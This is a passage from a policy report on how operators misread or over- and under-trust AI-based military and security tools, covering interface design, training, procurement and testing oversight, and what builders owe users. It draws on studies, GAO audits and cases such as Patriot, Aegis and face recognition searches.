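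Larwood and colleagues give an invented example in which an AI system recommends the order in which aircraft should land, but the controller cannot understand its advice in time. She may learn to ignore the advice, or follow it without understanding it. Analysts could use the same exercise to discover that a scanner's box will flicker on and off when a score hovers around 0.3. However, the method can only catch misreadings that the analysts imagine, and nobody at the Patriot office imagined a battery running for 100 hours. Larwood and colleagues have also not tested the method on a real project.

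### Procurement and testing since 2025

American policy has recently moved towards faster software development and less independent oversight of testing. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for all software in the Pentagon's weapon and business systems. The pathway is meant for frequent releases and regular contact with users, so it could provide some of what Aegis lacked.

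That November the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the Department of War (the Department of Defense's new name for itself) called for a "mandate to accept more risk" and a culture of speed instead of compliance. It promised earlier testing of new technology, with more testers and fewer managers overseeing them. Hegseth also put groups of programmes under "portfolio acquisition executives". *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that each executive is to be the single accountable official. One official with real authority might find it easier to reopen a bad design decision, but might also have more reason to protect a delivery date.

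The largest change to testing came from a May 2025 Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). Congress created this office in 1983 to oversee how the armed services test weapons in realistic conditions, and to report independently on the results. The office had 94 staff before the memo, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The memo cut it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

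GAO audited the results of the cuts in June 2026. Members of Congress who oppose the cuts quoted its findings in an August letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes the office oversaw from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. Some staff were covering kinds of warfare in which they had no expertise. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Such shortfalls could include displays that crews misread.

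Rapid programmes get the least of this oversight. Only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one fast-track route were on the office's list in February 2026. GAO recorded concerns that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. A December 2025 GAO report also found that the Pentagon's policies for most weapons spending mostly did not require programmes to involve testers early. According to the letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of the report's 13 recommendations by August.

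Ding's theory implies that losing some operational tests matters less if they come too late to change a design and users shape the software earlier. The Pentagon has not yet published evidence that users do so, and Ding warned in 2024 that its enthusiasm for agile methods was often about efficiency and far exceeded its use of them. Crews can also learn from late tests about faults that nobody has repaired, as they should have from the Patriot tests.

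He was also unsure that continuous releases suit systems such as nuclear command and control, where a single error could be catastrophic. The Pentagon has begun to extend alternative buying methods to a nuclear-capable cruise missile and some missile-defence programmes, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*. Those methods do not necessarily include continuous software releases, but they apply faster procurement to systems closer to the ones that worried him.

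Congress responded to the staff cuts by requiring the Pentagon, in the 2026 defence act, to request enough money for the test office to do its legal duties. Senator Warren's office reports that by 31 July 2026 the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Ding had used one of these reports to check whether the Navy was involving its crews in redesigning the *McCain*'s controls.

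## Interface design as a remedy

Matt Jaffe wanted the Aegis displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Admiral Crowe asked the Navy to examine the same idea. The reasoning is that users would decide better if the display showed what the designer knows. That is true only if somebody has the information and the user has time to read it, understands it, and makes a better decision because of it.

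Jaffe's indicator does well on most of these conditions. The computer had the altitudes, sailors can read an arrow quickly, and they all know what "climbing" means. The indicator's effect on the decision is less certain, since Crowe thought the false altitude was probably not decisive. Other proposals are weaker on the earlier conditions too.

### Whether the information exists and arrives in time

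Some useful information, such as the score behind the red box or the date of a satellite image, is already in the system but not shown on the display. Other facts, such as a scanner's poor results on blades, are in the builder's files. But nobody knows how likely an alarm is to be right about an object unlike anything in the training images, and a designer asked to show a confidence figure may show one anyway. The Air Force's overconfident experimental targeting system had such a figure.

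Users' time is scarcer than space on their screens. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The software did much of that work, so each person did not have to read a hundred times as much, but a team that small still has little attention to spare for extra lines on a display. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised that concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

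Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a last-moment human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's error in combat, because time is short and decisions are often irreversible. If so, when an interface shows a fact matters as much as how it shows it. A planner who learns that a photograph is old while drawing up a target list can still act on that information, but a Patriot crew that learns an identification is weak with one minute left can do very little.

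### Graded alarms

At the checkpoint, every score above 0.3 produces the same red box, so a bag that scores 0.31 looks just like one that scores 0.95. A graded alarm could draw an amber box for scores from 0.3 to 0.8 and keep red for higher ones. The example below uses invented figures and assumes that 10,000 bags pass through the scanner and 20 of them hold weapons.

| Alarm | Bags flagged | Flagged bags with weapons | Chance that the alarm is right |
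|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm: red above 0.3 | 517 | 18 | 3.5% |
| Graded alarm: red above 0.8 | 32 | 12 | 37.5% |
| Graded alarm: amber from 0.3 to 0.8 | 485 | 6 | 1.2% |

The scanner detects no more weapons, but a red box is about ten times as likely to be right as a flag was before. An officer who used to search a random half of the flagged bags would have found about 9 weapons in roughly 260 searches. If she now searches only the bags with red boxes, she finds 12 weapons in 32 searches. But an officer who used to search every flagged bag found all 18 weapons in them, and she will do worse if the amber boxes lead her to skip some bags.

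Graded alarms therefore help most where people already ignore many alarms. The officer still has to decide how to respond to each grade. In Hügli and colleagues' 2020 experiment, screeners followed alarms only as often as the alarms were right. If the officer treated red boxes the same way, she would leave most of those bags unopened, although more than a third hold weapons.

### Showing uncertainty

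Another option is to print a confidence score beside the box. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026) explains how two trained people could read "90% confident" in opposite ways. An airport officer deciding whether a bag is free of threats may find 90 percent too low and search the bag, because a missed bomb would be catastrophic. A clinician, who expects diagnoses to be uncertain, may find the same figure implausibly high. Either reading could change with the number of decisions still waiting.

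A count from the officer's own checkpoint, such as "about 3 in 100 bags with this mark held a weapon", would be easier to interpret. The builder cannot supply this figure from laboratory tests, because it depends on how often bags at that airport contain weapons. The airport could estimate the figure from past searches, but for bombs it may never have a real case to count.

Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a language model's wording can also convey uncertainty if it matches the model's internal probability. This works only for doubts that the probability reflects. A model can give a high probability to a summary of an outdated report because nothing in the text indicates that the report is outdated.

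### Showing dates, sources and missing checks

Dates and sources are easier to show than estimated values because they usually come with the data. American records still listed the school at Minab as a military site when it was struck, so showing a date beside each target is an obvious proposal. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns about outdated targeting data, but also warns that AI systems already produce more data than people can process. Adding a date to every item would make outdated data easier to notice, but would also give people slightly more to process.

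A list of sources can also reassure people too much. Jatho and Kroll point out that when a system draws on more data than its operator can absorb, she may come to feel justified only in agreeing with it. A target listed with "14 sources" looks well supported even if 12 of them copied the same old database entry. The interface would be more useful if it showed how many sources are independent and how old the newest of those is, but it can do this only if somebody recorded where each source got its information.

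In a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a reader named Clive Robinson raised a related problem. An analyst who can see a system's inputs still cannot tell whether she is seeing all of them. The remedy is to show what the system did not check, for example by putting "two of five sources missing" at the top of the captain's port summary. That line is easy to write because the captain knows there are five sources. But a designer can list only the missing checks that somebody has thought of, so the display may omit the most dangerous gap.

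### Asking for the user's view first

Software can also hide its answer until the user has entered her own. This is meant to keep her judgement independent, since Howard and colleagues found that a "same person" label made volunteers more likely to say that two faces matched. It also gives the organisation that deploys the software a record of both answers, which it could later use to work out whether the user or the software tends to be right on each kind of case.

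The evidence for this technique is mixed. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study answered before seeing the algorithm's verdict. The verdict helped on average, but wrong verdicts still lowered their accuracy. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) used the same order in a target identification task with military cadets.

Committing first also takes time, because the user has to judge every case from scratch. A detective with one pair of photographs can reasonably do that, but a planner whose software has searched thousands of square miles for vehicles cannot, because she would have to search the same area herself before seeing the results.

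### The transparency model

Each technique so far adds one kind of information. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out a more systematic model of what an "agent", meaning a robot or program that makes and carries out plans, should show its operator. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, why, and what is likely to happen next, and the model has a level for each. The levels below are as Chen, Barnes and colleagues define them, with example drone messages invented for this report.

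- **Level 1** is the agent's current actions and plans: "Flying to the bridge along the river."
- **Level 2** is its reasoning: "The road is shorter but passes an enemy radar."
- **Level 3** is its projection of future outcomes: "Arrival in 12 minutes, with fuel for 20 minutes over the bridge."

The levels help identify what information was missing in earlier accidents. The helmsman of the *McCain* needed level 1 information because he could not tell which station controlled the steering. The Patriot crews who shot down Nathan White's aircraft needed level 3 information. They presumably knew that "ready" prepared the launchers, but a display reading "if you set launchers to ready, the system will fire" would have shown them the consequence.

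Chen and her colleagues tested the model in simulations for two projects. Autonomous Squad Member concerned a small ground robot that accompanies infantry, and in IMPACT one person directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent. They report that, across these studies, operators consistently performed better as the agents became more transparent, and also considered the transparent agents more trustworthy. In IMPACT, performing well meant choosing the better of two plans. The agent sometimes recommended the worse one, so an operator who always agreed with it would have made mistakes.

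This is the best evidence that showing operators more information can improve their decisions. However, it comes from the group that devised the model, and from simulations in which the experimenters controlled what information the agent had. Rising trust is also hard to interpret by itself, because an operator who trusted the agent more in every case, including when it was wrong, could still score better overall if the agent was usually right.

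The model describes the agent's reasoning but cannot correct the data behind it. At level 2, a targeting agent could show that it recommends a building "because the target database lists it as a military site". That explanation would be accurate even if the entry were out of date, and it would protect people only if the planner asked how old the entry was.

### Black Box Warfare

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, found that soldiers trusted AI too little, whereas most research on transparency assumes that people trust machines too readily. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, wrote the paper with Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses to help choose targets, and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

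The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a simulated scenario in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer the human analysts out of concern about the AI's limits and who would answer for its errors.

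In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

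One of the experiments added "explainable AI" features, which show users the basis for a recommendation. A reader's comment on Schneier's post says that each scenario then came with three pieces of source data. According to the study's abstract, the added features reduced the aversion to AI and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. Shereshevsky makes a stronger claim, that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups. Neither summary gives effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the difference in wording matters.

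The study is valuable because it tested military personnel on a realistic display. But the outcome in these accounts is approval of a strike, which measures agreement with the recommendation and doesn't show whether participants approved the right strikes. Suppose participants approved 80 percent of the strikes that human analysts proposed and 60 percent of those that the software proposed, but only half of the proposals from each source were sound. They would have favoured the humans and still approved too many strikes from both. A finding that people defer to AI less than to humans therefore doesn't rule out that they defer to it too much.

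For the same reason, the lower approval for AI is under-reliance only if the rejected recommendations were right. Hesitating over a strike that would kill many civilians may be good judgement, and the participants may have been too quick to believe the human analysts. The same commenter noted that approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. None of these traits is evidence about a target, so approval is a poor measure of whether a recommendation is correct.

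Shereshevsky's legal work gives another reason for caution about a display that raises approval. The laws of war permit but do not require attacks on lawful targets, and armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons. He and Yuval Shany, a law professor, argue that AI could erode this restraint by supplying far more lawful targets than people could find alone. If explanations make soldiers readier to approve such targets, destruction could grow even if every strike were lawful. He presents this argument as theory, and the experiment did not test it.

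The result also conflicts with reports from the war in Gaza. Another commenter quotes the paper's description of Lavender, an Israeli system said to have identified more than 37,000 targets. According to the paper, many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wonders whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching, which is possible. An operator with hundreds of targets waiting also has much less time for doubts than a volunteer with a few scenarios, and the Gaza reports do not measure how often the approvals were wrong.

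### More trust without better decisions

The Small Wars Journal essay says there is substantial evidence that transparent design can raise trust in AI without improving decisions, but it doesn't describe that evidence. Steyvers and colleagues' study, which measured both trust and correctness, found that longer explanations had this effect. The study used exam and trivia questions, which are very different from choosing targets, but a planner who reads a fluent justification for a strike faces a similar problem.

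Extra information can also have no influence on people. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 Australian officer cadets on a task that had a right answer. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed a shot only after positive identification of hostile intent. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had labels, either correct or wrong, that imitated image-recognition software, and others had none.

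Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the share of correct decisions. The object the stranger carried mattered far more. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the clearer version of the first series, cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent when he had a camera. Many cadets were apparently shooting at people with cameras, so correct labels could have prevented many errors.

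Dobos and colleagues suggest two reasons why it did not. The cadets may have ignored the labels altogether because the researchers had told them beforehand that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust what they see over a machine's description of the same scene. With only 81 participants, the study may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect, and a calm task on a computer screen may not predict behaviour in combat.

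Designers should warn users that the software makes mistakes, but the result still shows that a user can respond by disregarding the software even when it is right. Saying where the mistakes occur may help more. A warning that "labels are often wrong beyond 300 metres" would give a cadet a reason to trust a label at 50 metres, if tests had established such a limit.

In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) proposes judging people, data, models, interfaces and institutions together, by whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, support sound reasoning under uncertainty, and improve decisions through feedback. A display could meet the first test and fail the last if its users rarely learn how their decisions turned out. Jatho and Kroll likewise want the military to test people and machines as one system. On either view, a survey showing that operators like a new screen is weak evidence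 that it works.

### Redesigning a target alert

Displays seem most likely to help when they give users a relevant fact that they cannot see for themselves and can act on, such as the date of a photograph. Suppose a planner opens a target record that says only "military site". She might think the software has just examined the place, when it has only copied a label from a database. A redesigned alert could have these three lines.

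| New line | What it correctly tells the planner | What she could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Database lists this as a military site; entry last changed in 2011 | The label comes from an old record | She may think somebody confirmed the site's use in 2011 |
| Newest image: May 2019; last examined: June 2019 | Nobody has recorded looking for changes since then | On another record, she may take a recent image to mean that somebody compared it with the label |
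| Not done: comparison with newer images, search of public maps, search of other intelligence databases | The lack of a warning says nothing about these checks | She may assume that every check not on this list took place |

The second line needs both dates, because an image from last week offers little protection if no one has examined one for years. The third line needs a record of every check, including those made in other programs. If an analyst compares the images in an unconnected tool, the alert will wrongly show the comparison as missing. The integrator would have to build that connection, which is harder than adding a line of text.

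A command could test the redesign by adding known outdated records to a practice list. Half the planners would see the old alert and half the new one, and the command would count how many outdated records each group caught and how many good ones each group wrongly rejected. This would measure how accurately planners judge the records, which a count of approved strikes cannot do.

If the new lines take 20 seconds to read, a planner who reviews 50 targets a day, the rate at which Shereshevsky imagines an AI system producing them, spends about 17 more minutes reading. Acting on what she reads takes longer. If 20 of the 50 targets have old images and comparing each with a newer one takes 15 minutes, she needs another five hours. At the same proportions, an opening assault on 1,000 targets would require 400 comparisons and 100 hours of work, or five hours for each member of a 20-person team. A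 command could manage that if the work began days before the strikes, but hardly in the last hour.

The new lines can also become another warning that planners ignore. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 records are mistakes and 8 of those are among the 400 with old images. Only 1 comparison in 50 would uncover a mistake, and a planner who had made 49 without finding one might well skip the next. The designer could keep the dates in plain type and reserve a coloured warning for records that another source contradicts, such as when a public map shows a school at the site. That would direct attention to the records most likely to be wrong. But planners would soon learn to look for the colour, and a record without it could seem safe even if nobody had consulted a map. Every record would therefore still need the line listing the missing checks, and planners would have to keep reading it.

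## Training and procedures as a remedy

The redesigned target alert would help only a planner who has been taught what its three lines leave out. "Training" can mean at least three things, with different effects. Operating training teaches how to use the controls, for example to enlarge an image or clear a bag. Limits training teaches when the system fails, for example that a scanner detects guns well but blades poorly. In override practice, the officer has to contradict the scanner while the queue waits, and then learns whether she was right.

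Operating training can raise a user's confidence without improving her judgement, because the system nearly always works while she is learning. Suppose a scanner misleads its user in 1 case out of 200. A trainee who works through 50 ordinary cases has a 78 percent chance (0.995 to the power of 50) of never seeing it fail. She becomes faster, and her instructor can see the improvement. She also learns that the scanner is usually right, but not how to recognise a case where it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment*, the 2026 experiment with military cadets, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more errors of over-reliance with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

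Instructors can add scanner failures to training exercises, much as airports insert stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. But a trainee who sees the scanner fail in every fifth exercise may start to distrust a machine that is nearly always right, so she also needs to know how often it fails in real use and under what conditions.

### A little knowledge of AI

Training on a system's limits assumes that people who know more about the system will rely on it more sensibly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, however, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) hypothesized that people who know least about AI would be the most likely to rely on it too little. People with a little knowledge would rely on it too much, because they think they understand AI but can't yet see its limits. People who know a lot would rely on it about the right amount. If they are right, a one-day introduction to AI could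 replace distrust with overconfidence.

They tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some of these advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

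Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. Other things being equal, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to a peak of 25 percent further up the index, then fell to 16 percent at the top. Lectures and briefings mostly add to familiarity, meaning how much people have heard or read about AI. For familiarity alone, the rise was larger, from 19 percent to a peak of 29 percent, before the chance fell to 22 percent.

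The shape fits the hypothesis, but changing an answer is not the same as over-reliance, since about half of the advice was right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so accepting help was often reasonable. The upper end of the curve may also rest on few people, because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Nobody in the study received training in AI, and people who already know a lot about it may be more careful for other reasons, so the curve doesn't show how a course would affect a particular soldier. It is still a good reason to check whether short courses make people overconfident.

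### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task for *What is Human in Judgment*, which Kahn and Horowitz wrote with Laura Resnick Samotin of the academy. The paper compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The academy teaches all cadets to work with AI, and the cadets scored 0.41 out of 1 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the survey group.

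The study measured over-reliance by how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. It counted only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| AI was right, but the person did not switch | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
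| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. In that row, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 percent lower than the public's, a large difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is much less clear that training in AI explains the difference between the cadets and the public sample, mainly because there was no comparison group of cadets without the training. In the same analysis, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, although the analysis looked for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one. The cadets were also much better at the task, and five practice rounds are a crude way to adjust for that. They answered three years later than the public sample, which came from nine countries, and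 they earned a little course credit.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore write in the latest version of their paper that their results suggest that training has an effect but cannot definitively prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), makes a stronger claim. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

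The paper also concludes that under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance in both groups, but the table's fourth row is weak evidence for this. According to the paper, the analysis included only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. The 236 cadets would have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have contradicted them in only about half. The total of 516 suggests that the count includes nearly all 524. If so, many of the 229 rounds counted as rejections were ones in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

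The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person, whereas the Israeli soldiers were more willing to approve strikes that human analysts proposed. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, and the paper treats it as a sign of calibrated reliance. In this experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to an assurance they couldn't check. An officer with the same habit could put too much trust in a developer's marketing claims.

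A survey like this can show little about combat. Half the cadets finished it within 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification from the start. The survey also could not measure how people respond when no warning comes. Each cadet worked alone, without a commander or a standing order that favoured the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin themselves warn that procedures can direct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves, and they suggest experiments with teams and with more experienced personnel.

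### Patriot and Aegis

Standing orders are central to Kahn and colleagues' 2024 comparison of the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The two systems offer a similar range of modes, from manual identification to automatic firing.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and the training emphasised rote drills. Hawley, the Army psychologist, adds that training before 2003 focused on certifying crews for duty. Crews qualified by completing set procedures, so they could pass without having to question a classification.

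Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified aircraft. Hawley writes that the launchers fired automatically at the Navy F/A-18, so the two accounts may not agree on every incident. But if an operator confirmed a wrong target, requiring human consent was not enough to prevent the error, because the crew had learned to give that consent.

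The Navy gave people a larger part in identifying aircraft. With Aegis, several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, share the work, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, and tells crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply. If time is short, however, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy", even though a fault may explain the missing reply.

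The Navy's training and procedures did not prevent the *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues attribute the failure to a crew under extreme stress that did not take in what Aegis was correctly showing. They also state that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no correct identification to reject and was relying on a colleague's label. Each extra person can catch a mistake but can also make one that colleagues repeat. The Navy's practices prepared sailors to doubt the equipment, which gives little protection against mistakes made by a confident colleague.

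The comparison can't show which service had the better approach. The manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had been trained. Patriot also had to stop ballistic missiles, a task Hawley considers too fast and complex for direct human control. If the Army had copied the Navy's staffing, it might have avoided the friendly-fire deaths but let real missiles through.

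### What the Army changed after 2003

Hawley's team, which began investigating the Patriot shootdowns in 2004, found that the crews had done what they were trained to do. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director who had ordered the launchers to "ready", because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted.

The team's main training proposal was to aim for expertise, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) as the ability to think critically about an unfolding situation. Research suggests that even competence at a job like this takes several years of full-time work. Soldiers rarely stayed that long because the Army's ordinary personnel rules kept moving them to other posts.

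The team worked with the Army's air defence school to build a demonstration course on "deliberate practice", in which expert instructors give trainees cases that stretch their skills. Soldiers from a working Patriot unit tried it, and Hawley reports positive results, though he gives no figures and was judging his own project. Afterwards the Army let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a later desktop module that similarly gives less experienced crews practice with complex firing decisions.

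The Army also added a control called Weapon Safe, which required an operator to consent to each engagement. It replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby, which had gone wrong in the F/A-18 incident. This design improvement changed how crews used the system and so required more training, which mildly surprised Hawley's team.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This blunter procedure reduced the risk to friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile can arrive before a unit receives permission to fire, and Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came during the campaign, so the rule was never tested against one.

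By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley thought was perhaps its most important change. Its courses included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees to query the system about how it had classified an aircraft. Trainees therefore learned about the system's limits and got some practice in overriding it. But the courses were not much longer than before, and crews still made similar errors in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

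Simulators are only a partial remedy, because it is hard to rehearse the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to step in. After more than 35 years with Patriot, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. His doubt deserves some weight because he had spent much of that time arguing for better training.

### Face recognition searches without training

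Police agencies have often started with less training than the Army's rote drills. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that all seven federal law enforcement agencies it examined had begun using face recognition services without requiring staff to take any training in face recognition. By April 2023 two required it. FEDagent's *Training Gaps in Facial Recognition Tech Leaves Federal Agents Vulnerable* identifies them as the US Marshals Service and Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. The FBI, Secret Service, CBP, DEA and ATF did not require training. GAO found that the agencies with data reported about 60,000 searches in all.

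Staff were running searches without any required training on how to interpret the results. According to FEDweek, the missing training would also have covered how the technology works and which photographs are suitable.

GAO made ten recommendations, including that the FBI introduce a training requirement, and the agencies agreed with all ten. Progress on related measures has been slow. Axios' *Feds need rules for using facial recognition tech* (2023) reported that the Justice Department's policy on face recognition had been delayed, partly by a lack of funding. GAO (2021) had earlier recommended that the firearms agency, ATF, track which outside face recognition systems its employees used. An agency can hardly make sure users are trained if it doesn't know who they are, but in August 2026 GAO still listed that recommendation as only partly addressed.

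Requiring a course also doesn't ensure that people take it. GAO asked the director of ICE to check periodically whether investigators had completed their required training. These findings cover only requirements and attendance. They don't show whether the training works, because they don't compare the mistakes of trained and untrained staff.

Passport staff with longer service were no more accurate in White and colleagues' study, which gives some reason to doubt that training improves face matching. A short course could teach an investigator why a match might be wrong without making her any better at spotting a wrong one. That favours procedures such as Detroit's, which requires independent evidence before police seek an arrest warrant, because an investigator can follow that rule even if she is poor at comparing faces.

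### Training and poor design

Critics can fairly object that training requires users to make up for poor design. The Army could have drilled every tactical director to remember that "ready" would fire the launchers if the computer was in automatic mode, but each new director would have had to learn this and recall it with a missile apparently on its way. Weapon Safe removed much of the danger for all of them at once. Training is also easy to promise after an accident, because it requires no change to the system and nothing of its builder. Hawley's team traced the crews' failings to decisions that developers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

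The reply is that users need training to interpret any display. The officer at the checkpoint can't learn from a red box that the scanner is poor at detecting blades, and Weapon Safe was useful only to crews who knew when to withhold consent. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max airliner in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, give both sides some support, because the design relied on pilots to correct it and they had not been prepared to do so. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and pilots could override it. Kahn and colleagues report that the company had not communicated the change well, and that US investigators found the pilots had not responded as Boeing's safety analysis assumed.

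The objection is strongest where a designer could show the missing fact or remove the hazard cheaply. Training sailors would have been a poor substitute for the altitude indicator that Matt Jaffe wanted. The case for training is stronger where the right response depends on circumstances the designer can't foresee, as when an officer must decide whether to trust a scanner with a type of device it has never scanned. An organisation fielding a system can get some evidence of which case it faces by testing crews on realistic failures before and after a course. If well-taught crews keep making the same mistake, another course is unlikely to stop them, and the money would be better spent on changing the system.

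## What builders must tell users and who answers for a misreading

An instructor can teach officers about a scanner's limits only if someone has told the airport what they are. A single accuracy figure isn't enough. Suppose a scanner detects 95 percent of guns but only 50 percent of blades, and four-fifths of the weapons in the builder's test were guns and the rest were blades. Its overall detection rate is 86 percent (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50). The builder can truthfully report that figure, but it hides the scanner's weakness on blades.

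### What a user needs in writing

The sheet below covers what the officer would need, with invented entries for her scanner.

| Entry | Example | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Finds guns and blades in hand luggage; does not look for explosives | Builder |
| Test conditions | 4,000 packed bags on new scanners; nobody tried to hide a weapon from the software | Builder |
| Error rates by condition | Boxes 95% of guns and 50% of blades; boxes 5% of harmless bags, or 9% on older scanners | Builder for new scanners, integrator for older ones |
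| Threshold | A box appears above 0.3; the airport chose this setting in March | Airport authority |
| Known failures | Often misses blades that lie edge-on to the X-ray beam | Builder, and officers who find others |
| Changes since the last version | Retrained in May; now boxes more power banks | Builder and integrator |

No single party could fill in the whole sheet. The builder may not know which threshold the airport chose, and the airport can't use ordinary screening to measure the hit rate on blades, because nobody opens the bags that officers clear. Somebody has to collect the entries and keep them current, and that job can easily go undone if no organisation is made responsible for it.

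The entries also have to be specific enough to act on, unlike the Patriot office's warning about "very long run times".

### Why the information does not arrive

Builders have commercial reasons to keep such a sheet vague. Competitors can see from results by condition where a product is weak, and a builder that lists known failures can lose a sale or help someone who sues. But trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold error rates from the public than from the scanner's users, since a buyer can sign a confidentiality agreement.

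Classification is a harder problem, because a list of what a scanner misses is also useful to smugglers. Managers at an airport with hundreds of officers may reasonably fear that one will leak it. They could instead tell officers, for example, to search every bag with a laptop inside, without explaining why. That protects the secret, but officers who don't know the reason can't apply it to a tablet or a games console.

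An integrator can also keep the builder's information from reaching users. The builder's documents go to its customer, which may be another software company, and they describe the model before that company connected it to sensors and databases. Müller and colleagues give integrators the task of ensuring that users can interpret and question what the system displays. For Mobile Fortify, the documents would have to pass from NEC through CBP to ICE before they could help an officer on the street.

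### American rules

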